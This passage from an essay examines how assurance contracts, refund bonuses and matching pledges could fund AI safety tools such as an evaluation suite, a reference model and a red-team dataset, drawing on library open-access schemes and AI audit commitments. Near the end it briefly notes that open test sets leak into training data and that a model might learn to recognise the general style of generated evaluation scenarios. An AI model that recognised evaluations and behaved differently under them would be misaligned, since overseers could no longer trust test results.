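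The offer shows that an organiser can gain by faking a pledge, a practical problem the theory leaves out. With nine pledges, Panickssery could have asked a friend to send a tenth and given the friend the $20 back. He would then have collected $180 from real pledgers instead of paying out $45. He didn't, and the deception would have done little harm here, because the nine pledgers would have got the review they had agreed to pay for. For a training run it might do a lot of harm, since the organiser would start work with less money than the budget required. A contract with a large bonus therefore needs somebody independent to hold the money and check the pledgers.

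For a use closer to AI safety, he suggested that such contracts could pay writers to summarise long research papers, such as Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seek power. A reader who values her time at $30 an hour and would spend two hours on the report might pay up to $25 for a good ten-minute summary. A writer who wants $60 an hour for six hours' work needs $360, and 20 readers paying $20 each would supply $400. The plan is workable at this scale because the writer risks at most $95 in bonuses, $5 to each of 19 pledgers, and readers can judge the writer by earlier summaries. It seems unlikely that the same approach could raise £360,000.

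People were suspicious of the Berkeley dinner offer. According to Mowzer's essay, the most popular comment called it a scam, and the next asked whether it was legal. The payment links also didn't work for the first few days, so the bonus wasn't the only problem. People are used to being asked for money, and an offer to pay them if a project fails looks like gambling. A company's lawyers would also ask whether such an offer was legal.

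Mowzer ran his own campaign in August and September 2023 to fund a month's work on a website where anybody could offer these contracts. He had wanted to raise $829, but a prediction market put the chance of success at only 30%, so he lowered the target to $629, which the market put at 45%. After Tabarrok mentioned the project on Marginal Revolution, many donations came in, and they continued after the target was met. The later donors' money wasn't needed to reach the target, and they could no longer hope for a bonus. Mowzer wrote that he didn't know why they had given, though presumably they liked the idea.

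That is encouraging for anyone hoping to raise money from goodwill, but it makes the campaign a poor test of the mechanism. The donors were largely readers of Marginal Revolution, the inventor's blog, and they were paying for a site to promote the mechanism. Most of the people who took up the book-review offer also came from that blog. A maintainer of red-team data could not count on that audience.

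Mowzer launched the site, EnsureDone, in November 2023 with three projects. He said that he would spend the following months finding customers and was unlikely to post again on LessWrong, the forum where he had announced the site. His only later posts there advertised meetups in Cape Town. No results for the three projects have appeared on the forum, which may mean that the projects failed or only that he stopped posting about them, as he had expected. Either way, EnsureDone has not had the public success that he hoped would persuade larger sites to adopt the mechanism.

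He had agreed with a critic that the main obstacle was that people didn't understand the contracts and took them for a scam. Wealthy institutions could overcome this more easily than a crowd, because they can pay someone to read the terms. For an individual with $20 to give, working out the rules may take more effort than the bonus is worth.

### Manifund

Manifund, the website where Arcadia Impact asked for help with Inspect Evals, builds a plain assurance contract into its ordinary grants. Applicants state the minimum they need to begin and the full amount they want. If offers don't reach the minimum by the closing date, donors get their money back.

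The rule's effect depends on the minimum each applicant chooses. Setting a high minimum helps an applicant only if it persuades donors to give more, and it risks losing everything raised. Someone who can hire a programmer by the week will therefore set a low one, and the project will start with a fraction of the money it needs. This is often right for upkeep. But a successful project on Manifund may have passed a minimum of a few thousand dollars and still be far from its budget, so Manifund's success rate would not be comparable with Kickstarter's.

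Assurance contracts can also collect promises to act instead of money. An applicant on Manifund asked for between £9,000 and £18,000 to build a site where anyone could create such a contract, and listed earlier attempts. Spartacus had been under construction for two years. CollAction had an attractive site, but its staff had to approve every project, which the applicant thought had stopped people from experimenting. Actuator had closed. It had tried to organise ten users to advertise the site but couldn't find enough.

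The applicant blamed most of this on poor design and noted that prediction markets had also struggled until Manifold built a pleasant site for them. That may be right, but even a site as pleasant as Kickstarter would have to attract people to public goods they could have without visiting it, which is harder than attracting people who want a board game.

Manifund's founders set it up with a more ambitious idea in mind, an impact market. Investors pay for a charitable project at the start and receive certificates in it. If the project turns out well, a philanthropist buys the certificates, so investors profit from picking good projects and bear the losses on those that fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* describes an early trial with 18 small projects. Five judges valued each project after it finished, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median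 valuation. Investors lost money on 17 of the projects and got back 25 times their investment on the other.

One round with a single enormous winner can't show whether investors had skill. In 2026 one of Manifund's founders concluded that tests on this scale had not been worth the complication. The team had built the first version of the site in under two weeks, but had to wait six months for the projects to finish before anyone could be paid. People with the judgement of a good early investor were scarce, and their time was worth more than the sums at stake. He also proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a 2026 conference, but nobody signed up.

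He had every reason to want the idea to succeed, which makes the admission more credible, and he still thinks impact markets are the best way to direct large-scale philanthropy. They are also much more complicated than an assurance contract, which needs no judges and no market in certificates. A plain refund adds almost no work to running an appeal. A refund bonus adds more, because somebody has to put up the money, hold it, explain it to every pledger and make sure the organiser doesn't supply the last pledge. Most of that work is the same for $200 as for $2 million, so it costs more than a book review itself but would be a minor expense on a multimillion-dollar training run.

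## Conditional pledges by institutions

For more than a decade, university libraries have been signing assurance contracts to fund scholarly books and journals that anyone can read online. Like AI companies and foundations, they have annual budgets, approval procedures and staff who read the terms. They can also free ride, since a library that pays nothing can still send its readers to the same books and journals.

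### Two hundred libraries and 28 books

Knowledge Unlatched, a nonprofit company founded in 2012, ran the clearest test. In October 2013 it offered to make 28 new humanities and social science books open access if at least 200 libraries pledged up to $1,680 each. That maximum was one two-hundredth of the $336,000 the 13 publishers wanted, which would cover the cost of producing a finished digital file of each book. If fewer than 200 libraries joined, none would pay and the books would not become open access. 297 libraries from 24 countries signed up and the price fell to $1,195 each, according to Montgomery (2014), in *Knowledge Unlatched*. An equal split of $336,000 would have been $1,131 each. Nearly half of the libraries were in North America, according to The Bookseller's *Knowledge Unlatched secures pilot support*.

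Many of these libraries would have bought some of the books anyway. The average cover price was $95, so a library that had planned to buy 18 of them would have spent more than the largest possible pledge. It would have saved even more if it hadn't pledged and the others had funded the books without it, but it was still better off pledging to a contract that succeeded than having no contract.

The threat to keep the books closed was also credible, because publishers would have gone on selling them if the pledges had fallen short. A nonprofit that builds alignment tools has no such fallback, because it wants people to use its work whether or not they pay.

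Consultants had warned Knowledge Unlatched that free riding would make the scheme fail, but in a survey before the pilot, only 18% of American libraries and 6% of British ones said it concerned them. Knowledge Unlatched published the names of the participants once 150 had joined. A further 97 libraries signed up after the 200th, when they could be certain of getting the books for free. Their money cut the bills of the libraries that had joined before them by up to $485 each, but opened no extra books.

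A selfish library would not have joined after the contract reached its threshold, but 97 libraries did. Montgomery points to the prestige of being a charter member and to research libraries' habit of working together. Some of the 97 may also have begun their internal approvals before the threshold was reached and finished late.

Public funding bodies in the United Kingdom paid half the fee for 70 libraries, £27,402 in total. They announced this after pledging had opened, so it may have persuaded some undecided libraries. But 227 libraries took part without the subsidy, so it probably did not decide the result.

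The number of pledgers only roughly indicated how much money the pledges would bring in. Libraries that also bought a printed copy or an e-book could deduct that title from their bill, and 113 of them claimed 702 such purchases. The deductions averaged about $60 and reduced the publishers' fees by roughly $42,000, though the publishers also had the income from the extra copies. The publishers relied on the libraries' own reports of what they had bought. An organiser who lets labs count staff time or computing towards a pledge would face a similar problem, involving much larger sums.

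Grants and founding libraries covered the cost of running the pilot, which took more than two and a half years from first workshop to last book. Knowledge Unlatched planned to add a levy to its fees in later rounds. After its 2019 round, it expected to open 410 books and 13 journals (Price, 2020, *Knowledge Unlatched Announces Results of 2019 Pledging Round*). After the 2023 round, the figure was about 269 books (Knowledge Unlatched, 2024). By then, Knowledge Unlatched was a brand of the commercial publisher Wiley.

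That is about a third fewer books. Free riding, tighter library budgets or higher book prices could explain the drop. Knowledge Unlatched also has imitators that ask the same libraries for money, such as the scheme described in *Taylor & Francis Collaborative Funding Pilot Releases 26 OA Titles* (2024). Still, ten years after a pilot that made 28 books open access, Knowledge Unlatched was doing the same for hundreds.

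### Journals that open if subscribers renew

Subscribe to Open applies a threshold to journal subscriptions, which libraries already buy. Raym Crow, Richard Gallagher and Kamran Naim set out the model in 2019, and Techdirt's *Fans Of Open Access, Unite* quotes their explanation. A publisher offers a journal's existing subscribers a discount to renew. If enough of them accept, everybody can read that year's articles; otherwise, the paywall stays up. The publisher repeats the offer the next year.

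In an invented example, a journal is worth $1,500 a year to a library and costs $950 to renew. The table shows what the library gains.

| Renewals by other libraries | Gain from renewing | Gain from cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Enough without this library | $550 | $1,500 |
| Enough only if this library renews | $550 | 0 |
| Too few in any case | $550 | 0 |

Under an ordinary assurance contract, the bottom row would be zero in both columns, and a library that expected failure would have no reason to pledge. Here a subscriber gets the journal even if the threshold is missed. That private access serves the same purpose as a $550 refund bonus, but no sponsor has to fund it.

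The library's only reason to cancel is the hope that the journal will open without its renewal. It should renew if it puts the chance of that below 1 − 950/1,500, or 37%. This formula holds whatever the library expects other libraries to do, whereas for the six labs deciding whether to sign for an evaluation suite, it held only for a lab that expected all the others to sign.

Publishers have found ways to raise the figure. The mathematics publisher MSP set a deadline of 15 February 2026 for *Subscribe to Open* and charges late subscribers more. It also judges each of its five journals separately, so a library cannot rely on subscriptions to the popular ones to open the rest. De Gruyter Brill, a large academic publisher, gives online subscribers free access to a journal's archive. If the archive were worth $300 to the library in the example, the library should renew unless it thought the journal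 had at least a 57% chance of opening without its subscription.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, criticizes this feature as lock-in and imagines the publishers telling libraries, "It's not us you're hurting, it's the community." He has a point, because readers at poorer universities lose access when richer ones cancel. In another post, Downes discusses the opposite worry, that libraries will stop paying for a journal they could get for free, and Rick Anderson's question of whether a library would be any worse off if the model failed.

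So far, most libraries have kept paying. More than 180 journals had opened this way by 2024, according to Digital Scholarship's *What Have We Learned from Subscribe to Open?*. De Gruyter Brill's programme had 58 journals in 2025 and 124 in 2026, all of which met their thresholds. The programme has now succeeded six years in a row (Knowledgespeak, 2026). In February 2026, the Royal Society confirmed that enough libraries had signed up to open its remaining subscription journals, according to Academic Jobs.

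This record counts against the self-interested explanation. After six years in which every journal opened, a librarian could reasonably put the chance of success without her own library well above 37%, or even 57%, and she would then expect to save money by cancelling. Enough libraries renew anyway, which suggests that they also want the journals to be open, or that cancelling takes more effort than renewing. Libraries renew hundreds of journals at a time, often in bundles, without making a new case for each one. Someone organising pledges for alignment tools could likewise make them continue until the pledger cancels, though a company's finance department might object.

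AIP Publishing, which belongs to the American Institute of Physics, gave up on the Subscribe to Open model. Two of its journals, *Journal of Applied Physics* and *Physics of Plasmas*, had met their revenue targets in 2024 and 2025 despite a few cancellations. But the journals were growing and costs were rising, and the model gave AIP no way to raise more money, according to Information Today's *AIP Publishing Concludes the Subscribe to Open Pilot*. Inspect Evals has grown too, so a contract for its upkeep would need a threshold that rises with the workload, not one set at the previous year's income.

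Subscribe to Open is still the best precedent for funding upkeep, because it collects money every year. A funder who stops paying for a finished evaluation suite loses little at first, but a library that cancels can lose access to a full year's articles at once. A maintainer could imitate Subscribe to Open by writing new red-team prompts each year and releasing them to everyone if enough labs subscribe, or only to subscribers if too few do. This would give labs a selfish reason to pay, but the maintainer would have to be willing to lock out independent researchers in years with too few subscribers, which some funders would consider a betrayal of the project.

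The model also depends on production continuing when the threshold is missed. A journal that keeps 80% of its subscribers can still publish behind a paywall, but an organiser with pledges for half the price of a training run has nothing to give the labs that pledged.

### Physics journals and a philosophy encyclopedia

Particle physicists have used conditional promises to open most of their field's journals. CERN runs a consortium, SCOAP3, that pays publishers centrally so that neither authors nor readers are charged. Each country's share of the bill follows its share of the field's papers, with an allowance of up to 10% for countries that cannot pay. The organisers gathered promises of money before they asked publishers to bid. Unlike Knowledge Unlatched, SCOAP3 had no fixed threshold at which the contract took effect, but the publishers would not have given up subscriptions without enough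 promised money to replace them.

SCOAP3 launched in January 2014, about seven years after a detailed proposal in 2007. It cost around €5 million a year at first, and more than 3,000 libraries and research organisations in over 40 countries have taken part. Much of the money came from existing subscription budgets. Publishers reduced the participating libraries' subscription bills, and the libraries paid the savings to the consortium. SCOAP3 operates in multi-year terms, and the fourth runs from 2025 to 2027.

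Whole countries can free ride, because physicists in a country that pays nothing can read and publish on the same terms as everyone else. The consortium has survived this, perhaps because the quotas make it obvious who is paying less than their share. It also went ahead after the American Physical Society, which publishes some of the field's main journals, withdrew in 2013, a few months before the launch. The society joined in 2018. A group of six labs would find it harder to continue after losing a member.

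In the early 2000s, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* set out to raise an endowment of about $4 million, with roughly $3 million to come from libraries and the rest from Stanford. Hundreds of libraries together gave more than $2 million, and the encyclopedia is still free to read.

The encyclopedia kept the money although the libraries fell short of their target, so this was not an all-or-nothing contract. Instead, the libraries are to get their contributions back if the encyclopedia ever closes. Such a promise would suit funders who worry more about whether an evaluation library will exist in five years than about whether it will reach its budget this year. But the organiser could never spend the capital, and the tests may soon be obsolete.

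### Matching pledges

Funders of AI safety have made conditional pledges too, mostly as matching grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who also backs the AI Safety Fund. In its 2025 round, advisers recommended $34.3 million in grants, of which $9.7 million would be paid only to match gifts from other donors, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The evaluator METR could receive up to $428,000 in matching funds, and FAR.AI up to $719,000.

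According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants can request anything from 25 cents to several dollars for each dollar they raise, and they choose one of four deadlines. The fund gives extra weight in its calculations to applicants who request a match, because Tallinn's money then draws in other donors' money. It matches whatever part of the target the applicant raises, as long as the match comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter.

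A threshold would work very differently from a one-to-one match. Suppose a sponsor will give a charity up to $1.6 million. The table compares the match with a contract that releases nothing, and refunds every donor, unless outside gifts reach $1.6 million.

| Outside gifts | Charity receives with a match | Charity receives with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | $1.6 million | 0 |
| $1.5 million | $3.0 million | 0 |
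| $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $1.8 million | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |

A match makes giving cheaper. A donor who values an extra dollar of the charity's work at 60 cents won't give that dollar alone, but she will if the sponsor adds another, because she then gets $1.20 of value. A match therefore weakens free riding, but it doesn't reassure a donor who fears that the total will be too small to be useful, so it suits upkeep better than a training run.

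Donors respond to matches, though not quite as this arithmetic suggests. In an experiment published in 2007, Dean Karlan and John List sent about 50,000 letters on behalf of an American charity. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but a three-to-one match did no better than a one-to-one match. If donors were weighing the price of giving, the larger match should have raised more. They may instead have taken the match as a sign that the cause had a serious backer.

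The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran one of the largest campaigns with a match from Tallinn's fund. In December 2025 it set out to raise $6 million, and the fund would match the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, so MIRI claimed the whole match and raised $3.4 million in total.

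Only $515,000 had come in before Christmas Day. The other $1.29 million arrived in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on 31 December. MIRI thinks many donors rallied to secure the full match. Its first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, close to the matching limit, which suggests that the cap gave donors a target, much as a threshold would. But American donors often give in the last week of December for tax reasons, so the match explains only part of the late surge.

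If MIRI's $6 million goal had been the threshold of an assurance contract, MIRI would have had to return everything on New Year's Day. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funds Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. MIRI evidently had not foreseen these gifts, since it had expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising. But its 350 donors may now expect similar gifts if a future campaign falls short. It will be hard for any well-known AI safety organisation to convince donors that missing a threshold would end a project.

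The matches are also less firm than a contract, since the fund describes them as a strong intention with no legal force. The fund counts gifts that donors had already planned, or made without knowing about the match, so some of Tallinn's money matches donations that would have come anyway. These loose terms hardly matter for a match, where the worst outcome is a slightly smaller budget, but a pledger under an assurance contract needs more certainty.

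### Paying labs to inspect one another

In October 2026 the public-interest organisation SFC offered $5 million to $20 million to get rival labs to help check one another's safety before they release models. These "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" (ISPA) inspections would look for dangers such as a model being stolen, or data leaking from the sealed environment where a lab tests the model. The terms come from *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026).

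Each inspection involves three organisations. An independent auditor outside government starts the inspection and runs it on the public's behalf. A rival lab works as the auditor's contractor, supplying experts, computing power and AI systems. The lab under inspection agrees to let both in. If two labs inspect each other, these count as two separate inspections, each with its own auditor.

Tallinn is giving at least $5 million, and will add up to $5 million more by matching other funders at a ratio of 1:2. If that means one dollar from him for every two from them, the others would have to give $10 million to get the full match, and the total would be $20 million, the top of the advertised range. His first $5 million does not depend on anyone else, and the reported terms do not require a minimum number of funders or labs.

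For the labs, other obstacles probably matter more than money. A lab that admits a competitor's engineers risks exposing its secrets, and it looks foolish if no one else does the same. The heads of the leading American labs also get along badly. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, recalls that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, now calls its chief executive "Scam Altman".

A conditional pledge could ease labs' fear of being the first to admit inspectors. Each lab could promise to admit them if, say, three named rivals made the same promise, and none would be bound until all had signed. No one would need to pledge money. A mutual inspection between two labs is already a contract of this kind, because either can refuse inspectors unless the other admits them. A larger group would be harder to assemble, but it would leave fewer labs to benefit from the public's greater trust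 in the industry without being inspected themselves.

The American government got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The shared deadline gives each company some assurance that the others will act too. But each will hire its own auditor, so the agreement does not commit them to pay for anything in common.

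### How far labs resemble libraries

Unlike a library, which loses nothing when another library's readers get a free book, a lab may lose customers when an open tool improves a rival's models. If six labs each value an evaluation suite at $3 million and each pays $2 million for it, each lab gains $1 million and its five rivals gain $5 million between them. A lab that counts each dollar of a rival's gain as a loss of more than 20 cents to itself will refuse to pay, even if its refusal means the suite won't be built.

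Free riding makes the rivalry problem worse. If five labs pay $2.4 million each and the sixth pays nothing, each paying lab gains $600,000 while its rivals gain $5.4 million, more than half of which goes to the lab that did not pay. A lab would then refuse to pay if it lost more than about 11 cents for every dollar its rivals gained. A rule that every lab must join prevents a competitor from getting the tool for nothing, an advantage that libraries do not need.

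But many safety tools may benefit a lab when its rivals use them. A serious accident at one lab could bring lawsuits and new rules for all of them, so each has some interest in its rivals' tests being good. Labs have also paid for common projects without any threshold. Five frontier labs, for example, sponsor the latest benchmark from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that measures AI reasoning. However, a high score on that benchmark is better publicity than a good result on a test for deception. I expect rivalry to be a small obstacle for evaluation software, a larger one for a reference model whose training data might help competitors, and the largest for inspections.

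The size of the payment differs too. A librarian could approve $1,195 for 28 books out of an ordinary purchasing budget, and Knowledge Unlatched needed only 200 libraries out of thousands. A contract for a $12 million suite would need $2 million from each of perhaps six candidates, so one sceptical executive could end it. SCOAP3 and Subscribe to Open were also easier for libraries to agree to, since they were already paying for those journals. A lab has no subscription to redirect, although it may have engineers building tests that a shared suite would make unnecessary.

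Other users of alignment tools, such as government institutes, universities and nonprofit evaluators, look more like libraries because they do not sell models and they gain when others in the field run the same tests. But the nonprofits among them often depend on the same few donors. Tallinn's 2025 round included recommendations of $548,000 for METR and just over $1 million for a centre at RAND. Both organisations use Inspect Evals, and if each pledged money to maintain it on condition that the other did too, part of the money in both pledges would come from Tallinn.

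## Three contracts worked through

An organiser trying an assurance contract in 2027 would have to settle every line of the table below. The budgets are estimates based on what similar work has cost, but the values pledgers place on each good are invented.

| Term | Evaluation suite | Reference model | Red-team dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledgers | Six AI labs | Foundations, governments and donors of computing time | Firms that deploy AI models |
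| Cost | $12 million over four years | $5 million in cash and 2 million chip-hours | $4 million over two years |
| Threshold | All six labs at $2 million each | Both totals in full | 40 firms at $100,000 each |
| Deadline | 30 April 2027 | 15 September 2027 | Four months after launch |
| Refund bonus | $100,000 to each lab that pledged | 5% of the value of computing pledged in the first three months | $5,000 to each firm that pledged |
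| Bonus sponsor | A philanthropist | A foundation | The organiser |
| Deliverable | Open software with 12 groups of tests | A 32-billion-parameter model with its data, 150 checkpoints and analysis tools | 18,000 prompts, some of them held out at any time |
| Set aside for upkeep | $5.7 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |

### An evaluation suite pledged by labs

Twelve groups of tests at $450,000 each, the average AI Safety Fund grant, would cost $5.4 million in the first year. Upkeep would cost $1.5 million in each of the next three years, with about $500,000 for maintaining the software, roughly what Inspect Evals needs, and $1 million for replacing tests that newer models pass too easily. A trustee, lawyers and outside reviewers would cost $900,000. The last $1.2 million is a reserve that could pay for nearly ten months of upkeep if the labs did not renew.

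The obvious pledgers are the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) in September and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have an independent board committee review their progress. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration announced no means of enforcement. According to Stan, the companies are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, but no date is set for the auditors to finish. A deadline of 30 April would give each lab time to find out what its auditor would charge to write tests from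 scratch.

These duties should make a shared suite more valuable, because auditors need tests to run and each lab would otherwise pay for its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organisations already working as its evaluators. Suppose the suite saves each lab $1 million in duplicated work, raising its value to each lab from $3 million to $4 million. A lab that expects the other five to sign should then sign if it thinks the chance of getting the suite without signing is below one-half, compared with one-third if there were no audits.

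The audit budgets are large enough for such a saving. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A pledge of $2 million over four years would take 0.25% of Anthropic's yearly share. Demand for audits may also grow, because CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory.

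However, the contract could fail if one lab valued the suite enough to buy it alone. If the suite saved Anthropic 1.5% of its evaluation budget for four years, it would save $12 million, and the company could sensibly buy the whole suite. The other five labs would then have no reason to pay. Anthropic might still hold back, because a test is less convincing when the company being tested is its only funder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. A lab may therefore want its rivals to contribute even if it could pay alone, a motive that the standard theory of public goods leaves out.

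The accord also lets labs choose an easy audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A lab that wants an easy audit has little use for a hard test. Regulators could change that by requiring a minimum set of tests, but every lab would then have to run them whether or not it had helped pay for them.

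Some labs may not want a good suite to exist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme that followed in November was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four participating organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangement. A company can have good reasons to keep outsiders from reading its messages, so these limits are only moderate evidence that OpenAI fears what evaluators would find.

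Suppose a lab values the suite at $4 million but sees a 20% chance that the tests will expose a fault costing it $15 million in lost sales. The expected loss of $3 million reduces the suite's value to the lab to $1 million, which is less than the $2 million price, so the lab will refuse to join. If the contract requires all six labs to join, the lab with the most to lose from the tests can therefore stop the suite for everyone.

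A rigorous audit would weaken this motive. If the lab's auditor had a 75% chance of finding the same fault anyway, the suite would add only a quarter of the expected loss, or $750,000. The suite would then be worth $3.25 million to the lab, which should be willing to pay. A lenient audit would leave the lab as reluctant as before, so the looseness Desai describes affects funding as well as safety.

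The organiser can also ask the labs privately whether they would pledge, and leave out any that would not. If one lab were left out, a contract that required all five others to pledge $2.4 million each would still make every pledge pivotal. The sixth lab would get the suite for free, but staying out would not spare it embarrassment, because outside researchers could use the suite to test its public models.

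### After the labs have paid

Once the organiser has the money, it has less reason to do the work well, a problem economists call moral hazard. As a remedy, Cason and colleagues point to deferring the organiser's reward until after delivery, which Roland Strausz discussed in a 2017 paper on crowdfunding. A nonprofit is unlikely to disappear with the labs' pledges, but it might rush the last few tests to start on its next grant.

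Suppose the organiser could save 30% of the $5.4 million building budget, or about $1.6 million, by cutting corners, and reviewers would notice 80% of the time. To make cutting corners unprofitable, the trustee would need to withhold at least $1.6 million divided by 0.8, or about $2 million, until the reviewers had accepted the work. It could pay $1.7 million at the start, $1.7 million after the first six groups of tests passed review, and $2 million after the remaining groups passed. The organiser would need a loan to pay its staff in the meantime. The bonus sponsor could lend part of it, because its $500,000 is no longer at risk once all the labs have signed.

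Payment in stages gives someone the power to withhold money from an evaluator, which could compromise the evaluator's independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that for an evaluator to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern it or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. If the labs decided whether the organiser had earned its final $2 million, they could press it to soften a test that made them look bad. The trustee should therefore choose the reviewers, who should judge whether the tests run reliably and measure what the documentation describes, without considering how any lab scored.

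The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a funder can damage trust without proven wrongdoing. The research nonprofit Epoch AI published this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work the following month, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this agreement, but outsiders could not check.

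Three clauses would have prevented most of that trouble by requiring the organiser to publish the pledgers' names and payments when the contract took effect, tell every test writer who was paying, and give no pledger a test before its public release. Equal payments from six rivals also leave no single lab with special influence, though all six might still prefer easy tests. The organiser should therefore have the final say over what to include, and the labs should make any objections in public.

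Replacing the labs' money with philanthropy would not settle the matter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much AI safety work. An assurance contract helps a little here, because the philanthropist pays nothing towards the suite if the contract succeeds.

An open suite will also leak into training data, because developers collect text from the internet. The usual precaution is to put a distinctive string of characters in every test file so that developers can filter the files out, but this works only if they choose to. Tests from software like Petri, which generates a new scenario each time, are harder to memorise. A model might still learn to recognise their general style, so part of the $1 million a year for new tests should pay for changing it.

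American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so the labs' lawyers will ask about it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's effect on competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can generally recover only actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount. A cautious organiser would file within 90 days of the first signature, even if others had yet to sign.

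The act does not give the labs immunity or bind European regulators. It also doesn't cover exchanges of information beyond what the project needs about prices, costs or marketing. Sealed pledges to a trustee would help, since the labs would not have to discuss their budgets. The labs should also avoid agreeing to hold back any model that fails the suite, because a court might see that as rivals restricting supply. This clause may disappoint safety advocates the most, but a suite can be useful even if each lab decides alone what to do with the results.

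### What the bonus costs its sponsor

A $100,000 refund bonus would cover a lab's legal review about three times over. At most five labs can collect it, so the sponsor could lose no more than $500,000. Neither sum is likely to sway a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the bonus mainly removes the excuse that reviewing the contract would waste the legal department's time.

The organiser could instead let each lab choose the size of its pledge and use one of the bonuses that Cason and colleagues tested on students. The table scales up their results from a threshold of 300 experimental dollars to $12 million.

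| Refund bonus | Campaigns funded in the laboratory | Expected payment on $12 million | Most the sponsor could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | $0.86 million | $2.4 million |
| 20% on early pledges | 67% | $0.51 million | $2.4 million |
| Fixed sum for each pledge of at least an equal share | 63% | $0.61 million | $2.16 million |
| Fixed sum for the first five large pledges | 56% | $0.38 million | $1.2 million |

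The last row comes from a version that paid 6 to each of the first five students who pledged at least 50, when an equal share was 30. This version halves the worst case. It was also one of the few designs that earned a fundraiser more than offering no bonus did when the threshold was 10% above the project's cost, though only four groups tried it. An organiser who expects two or three labs to lead might find it the best value.

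A philanthropist could also simply buy the suite. Let W be what the suite is worth to the philanthropist, C its cost and b the expected bonus payment. Let p₀ be the chance of success without a bonus and p₁ the chance with one. Sponsoring the bonus beats doing nothing if

W > b/(p₁ − p₀),

because the bonus raises the chance of getting the suite by p₁ − p₀. A full grant costs C − b more than the bonus on average, and its advantage is that it delivers the suite in the cases where the bonus would have failed. So the bonus beats the grant if

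W < (C − b)/(1 − p₁).

With the 20% early bonus and the laboratory success rates, these limits are $2.2 million and $34.8 million. Someone who values the suite at $20 million should sponsor the bonus, while someone who values it at $50 million should buy it outright.

The range narrows quickly if labs respond less than students did. If the early bonus raised the chance of success only from 40% to 45%, the expected payment would rise to $0.87 million because the contract would fail more often, and the range would run from $17.4 million to $20.2 million. A cheap bonus is safer when nobody knows how well it will work. At the same success rates, the fixed bonus of $100,000 per lab would be worth sponsoring for anyone who valued the suite at between $5.5 million and $21.3 million.

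By this arithmetic, the people who care most about AI safety are poor bonus sponsors. They may well value a good suite above the upper limit. If so, they should pay for it themselves, and the labs will expect them to. A better sponsor would have a moderate interest in the suite and other uses for its money. An insurer that covers AI companies might qualify.

A grant is also better for work that a sponsor can fund a piece at a time. The $0.51 million a sponsor should expect to lose on the early bonus would cover about a year of full upkeep for Inspect Evals. That benefit is certain, whereas the bonus only makes a new suite more likely.

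### A reference model pledged in cash and computing time

The model would succeed Olmo 3 and come with the materials interpretability researchers need. Training it would cost about as much as training Olmo 3 did, at 1.4 million chip-hours and $2 per chip-hour. Sparse autoencoders would take another 200,000 chip-hours, and repeating failed runs would take 400,000. Eight staff for two years would cost $4 million, hosting and data $300,000, and a trustee and outside checks $200,000. The remaining $500,000 would keep the files online and pay someone to answer researchers' questions for five years, but would not pay for the next model.

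Two foundations and two government research bodies could each pledge $1.25 million, and two cloud companies or national computing centres could each pledge a million chip-hours. The assurance problem is severe here because the project can't train anything unless it gets both the money for staff and the chips. If the organiser had an 80% chance of raising the money and an independent 80% chance of raising the chip-hours, it would have only a 64% chance of raising both.

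The organiser can improve those odds by letting extra cash fill a gap in the computing total. The reverse would not work, since spare chip-hours cannot pay salaries. The contract should also measure computing in hours on a named type of chip. Otherwise, a company that lists a chip at $4 an hour but normally sells it for $2 could meet a "$4 million" pledge with half the computing the project needs.

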